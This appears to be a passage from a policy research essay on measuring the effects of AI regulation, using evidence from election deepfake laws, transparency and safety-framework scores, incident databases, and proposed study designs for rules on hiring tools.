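Twenty-six US states passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, looked for AI-generated material in the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. They found no detectable effect overall. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content under a state law, but the researchers caution that this does not show the laws caused the difference.

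A simpler comparison in the same paper gives the opposite result. Candidates in states that prohibited deceptive AI content had about 15% more AI content than candidates in states without a law. This may be because states where campaigns use more AI are more likely to legislate. A comparison of upstream-first and downstream-first states could mislead in the same way.

The study also measured more than the laws restrict. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, but the researchers counted all the AI content they could detect, and the X posts they collected went back five months. A campaign could therefore obey its state's law fully without changing these figures.

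Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks. They estimated what would have happened otherwise using a synthetic control, which combined other kinds of pornography on the same forums into a weighted mix that had followed a similar trend before the law.

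Sexual deepfake activity stayed at or above the expected level on all three forums, which suggests that users moved there from the closed site. The study cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the closure, and on one forum the increase began before either event.

The Act itself took effect in stages. Its criminal ban applied from May 2025, but platforms did not have to remove images on request until a year later. The study therefore covers a period when sharing the images was banned but platforms did not yet have to remove them. It is weak evidence that the early ban did not reduce harm by itself, and it cannot show whether starting with the platforms would have worked better.

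### Scores for transparency and safety plans

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The EU's obligations for AI models began in August 2025, but the timing alone does not show that regulation made developers more secretive.

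The method changed too much for that. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the number of companies that submitted their own reports fell from 14 to 7. Some of the decline in disclosure was real, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not in 2025.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice, including xAI, scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused this, because it appeared midway through their work. More open companies may have been more willing to sign. The researchers think the Code did affect what companies wrote about. Google, for instance, added harmful manipulation, a risk in the Code, to its safety framework.

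The next edition could provide a better test. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not what a model cost to build. Most companies score poorly on training data. If the same companies' scores rose for training data but not for costs, the duty would be a likely cause. Comparing subjects within each company also avoids the problem that every company sells the same model everywhere.

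Other assessments grade developers' published plans for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 plans against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A plan that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. These scores measure what companies promise, so they could show whether a law improved the plans but not whether companies followed them.

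Researchers also need to save old versions of published frameworks. Anthropic revised the framework it publishes under California's SB 53 in March, June and July 2026, changing some of its risk thresholds each time. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), the earlier versions were no longer on the hosting site when the study's data were collected. The company's list of changes remained, but a researcher would need the full texts to check it.

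The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades a wider range of safety practices. The French company Mistral came last in its 2026 index, and the institute contrasts this result with the EU's leading role in regulation. The contrast is weak evidence against the EU's rules, because they apply to any developer that sells models in the EU, including the American companies at the top. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that several of those companies had weakened earlier safety commitments. The grades alone are not enough to tell whether the companies would have weakened their commitments more without the EU's rules.

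### Incident counts and official tests

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. Before a harm enters an incident database, somebody has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and whoever runs the database has to find the report and accept it as relevant. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps as a series of filters. Many cases of biased hiring software are probably never detected.

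*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with a better source, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of reported collisions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. California also requires these companies to report the miles they drive, which matters because a rise in collisions may only mean that more cars are on the road. For hiring tools, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of applicants each tool screens.

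The same researchers looked for changes in deepfake incidents after several policies and found no improvement after the EU's AI Act. But their data end in September 2025, almost a year before the Act's duty to mark AI-made images began.

Press coverage also varies by country. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 47% of incidents in another database were in the United States. A comparison with Europe would partly measure what English-language journalists cover.

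Small changes could make some sources more useful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links 1,901 incidents to the provider and deployer of each system. If databases also recorded the underlying model and its version, researchers could see whether a model's problems recurred in other products. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched 73 million changes to projects on Hugging Face for references to the Act. Because each change is dated, such data could show whether downstream developers prepared before a deadline, though it would mostly show preparation in their documentation.

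Public testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, come closer to measuring safety because they test models directly. To compare results over time, they have to keep using the same test, even after it becomes easy for newer models. A higher score on a hacking test may reflect a more capable model rather than a less careful developer. These tests mostly cover severe risks, so they cannot show how an employer's version of a hiring tool treats applicants.

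### Tests that could begin now

When a law applies only to firms above a certain size, researchers can compare firms just above the limit with similar firms just below it. California's rules on automated decisions, which start in January 2027, cover businesses with yearly revenue above about $28 million. Researchers could compare hiring at employers just on either side of that figure. They would have to leave out smaller firms that the rules cover for other reasons, such as buying, selling or sharing the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households each year. They should also check for an unusual number of firms just under the limit, which would suggest that some had stayed there on purpose. This design would estimate the effect of an employers' duty, one of the two numbers needed for the interim comparison.

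Researchers could also follow one retail chain that uses the same hiring tool in Colorado and in a neighbouring state without such a law. Both sets of stores would get the developer's model updates, so the updates should affect them similarly. However, the chain might adopt Colorado's procedures everywhere, which would hide the law's effect. The comparison also needs the chain's 2026 records, because figures that begin in January 2027 would provide no earlier baseline.

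The test would need many applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants get interviews, and researchers want to know whether the gap between men's and women's interview rates changed more in Colorado than in a neighboring state. They need figures for men and women in each state, before and after the law, which makes eight groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, they need roughly 2,300 applicants in each group. For a change of one point, they need about 56,000 in each. Real studies would need more, because applicants to the same store are not independent of each other.

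In the EU, researchers have until December 2027 to collect a baseline. They could give the main hiring tools the same test résumés every three months, using realistic employer settings like those in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Employers could record monthly interview rates and the tool's version. Researchers should also note when each tool first goes on sale. A burst of launches in autumn 2027 would suggest firms were rushing to qualify for the legacy exemption.

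None of these designs varies the order itself, but a national authority could do so through its inspections. Few authorities will be able to inspect every firm in the first year, so one could randomly choose which to inspect first. It would inspect half of the firms that make hiring tools first and their customers a year later. For the other half, it would inspect the customers first. Each firm would be grouped with its customers, so they could share documents and advice without spoiling the comparison. This would test the order of enforcement rather than of legal duties, and a small country might have too few of these firms. It would still be the closest practical substitute for the 20 imaginary states.

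### Which results would count

Researchers should decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. The table's example is a difference of one percentage point in the gap between two groups' interview rates.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gap differs between the two orders in the interim period, then becomes the same | Order matters for a time |
| The gap still differs years after all the duties apply | Order has a lasting effect |
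| The whole margin of error lies within one point of zero at every stage | Order has no important effect on this harm |
| The margin of error runs from five points better to five points worse | The study cannot tell |
| Firms file different documents but the gap is the same | Order affects paperwork, with no sign of an effect on safety |

A difference would be more convincing if it appeared only where the duties apply. If interview rates changed just as much for jobs that employers fill without software, something other than the AI duties probably caused the change.

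Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result needs a separate test, because it predicts that a developer will do less about safety when only its customers have duties. From January 2027, Colorado will regulate hiring tools while leaving out most developers of general-purpose models. Researchers could run the same bias test on each developer's models before and after that date. Worse results would fit the prediction, especially if tests unrelated to hiring showed no decline. Unchanged results would be only weak evidence against it, because hiring in one state is a small part of a large developer's business.
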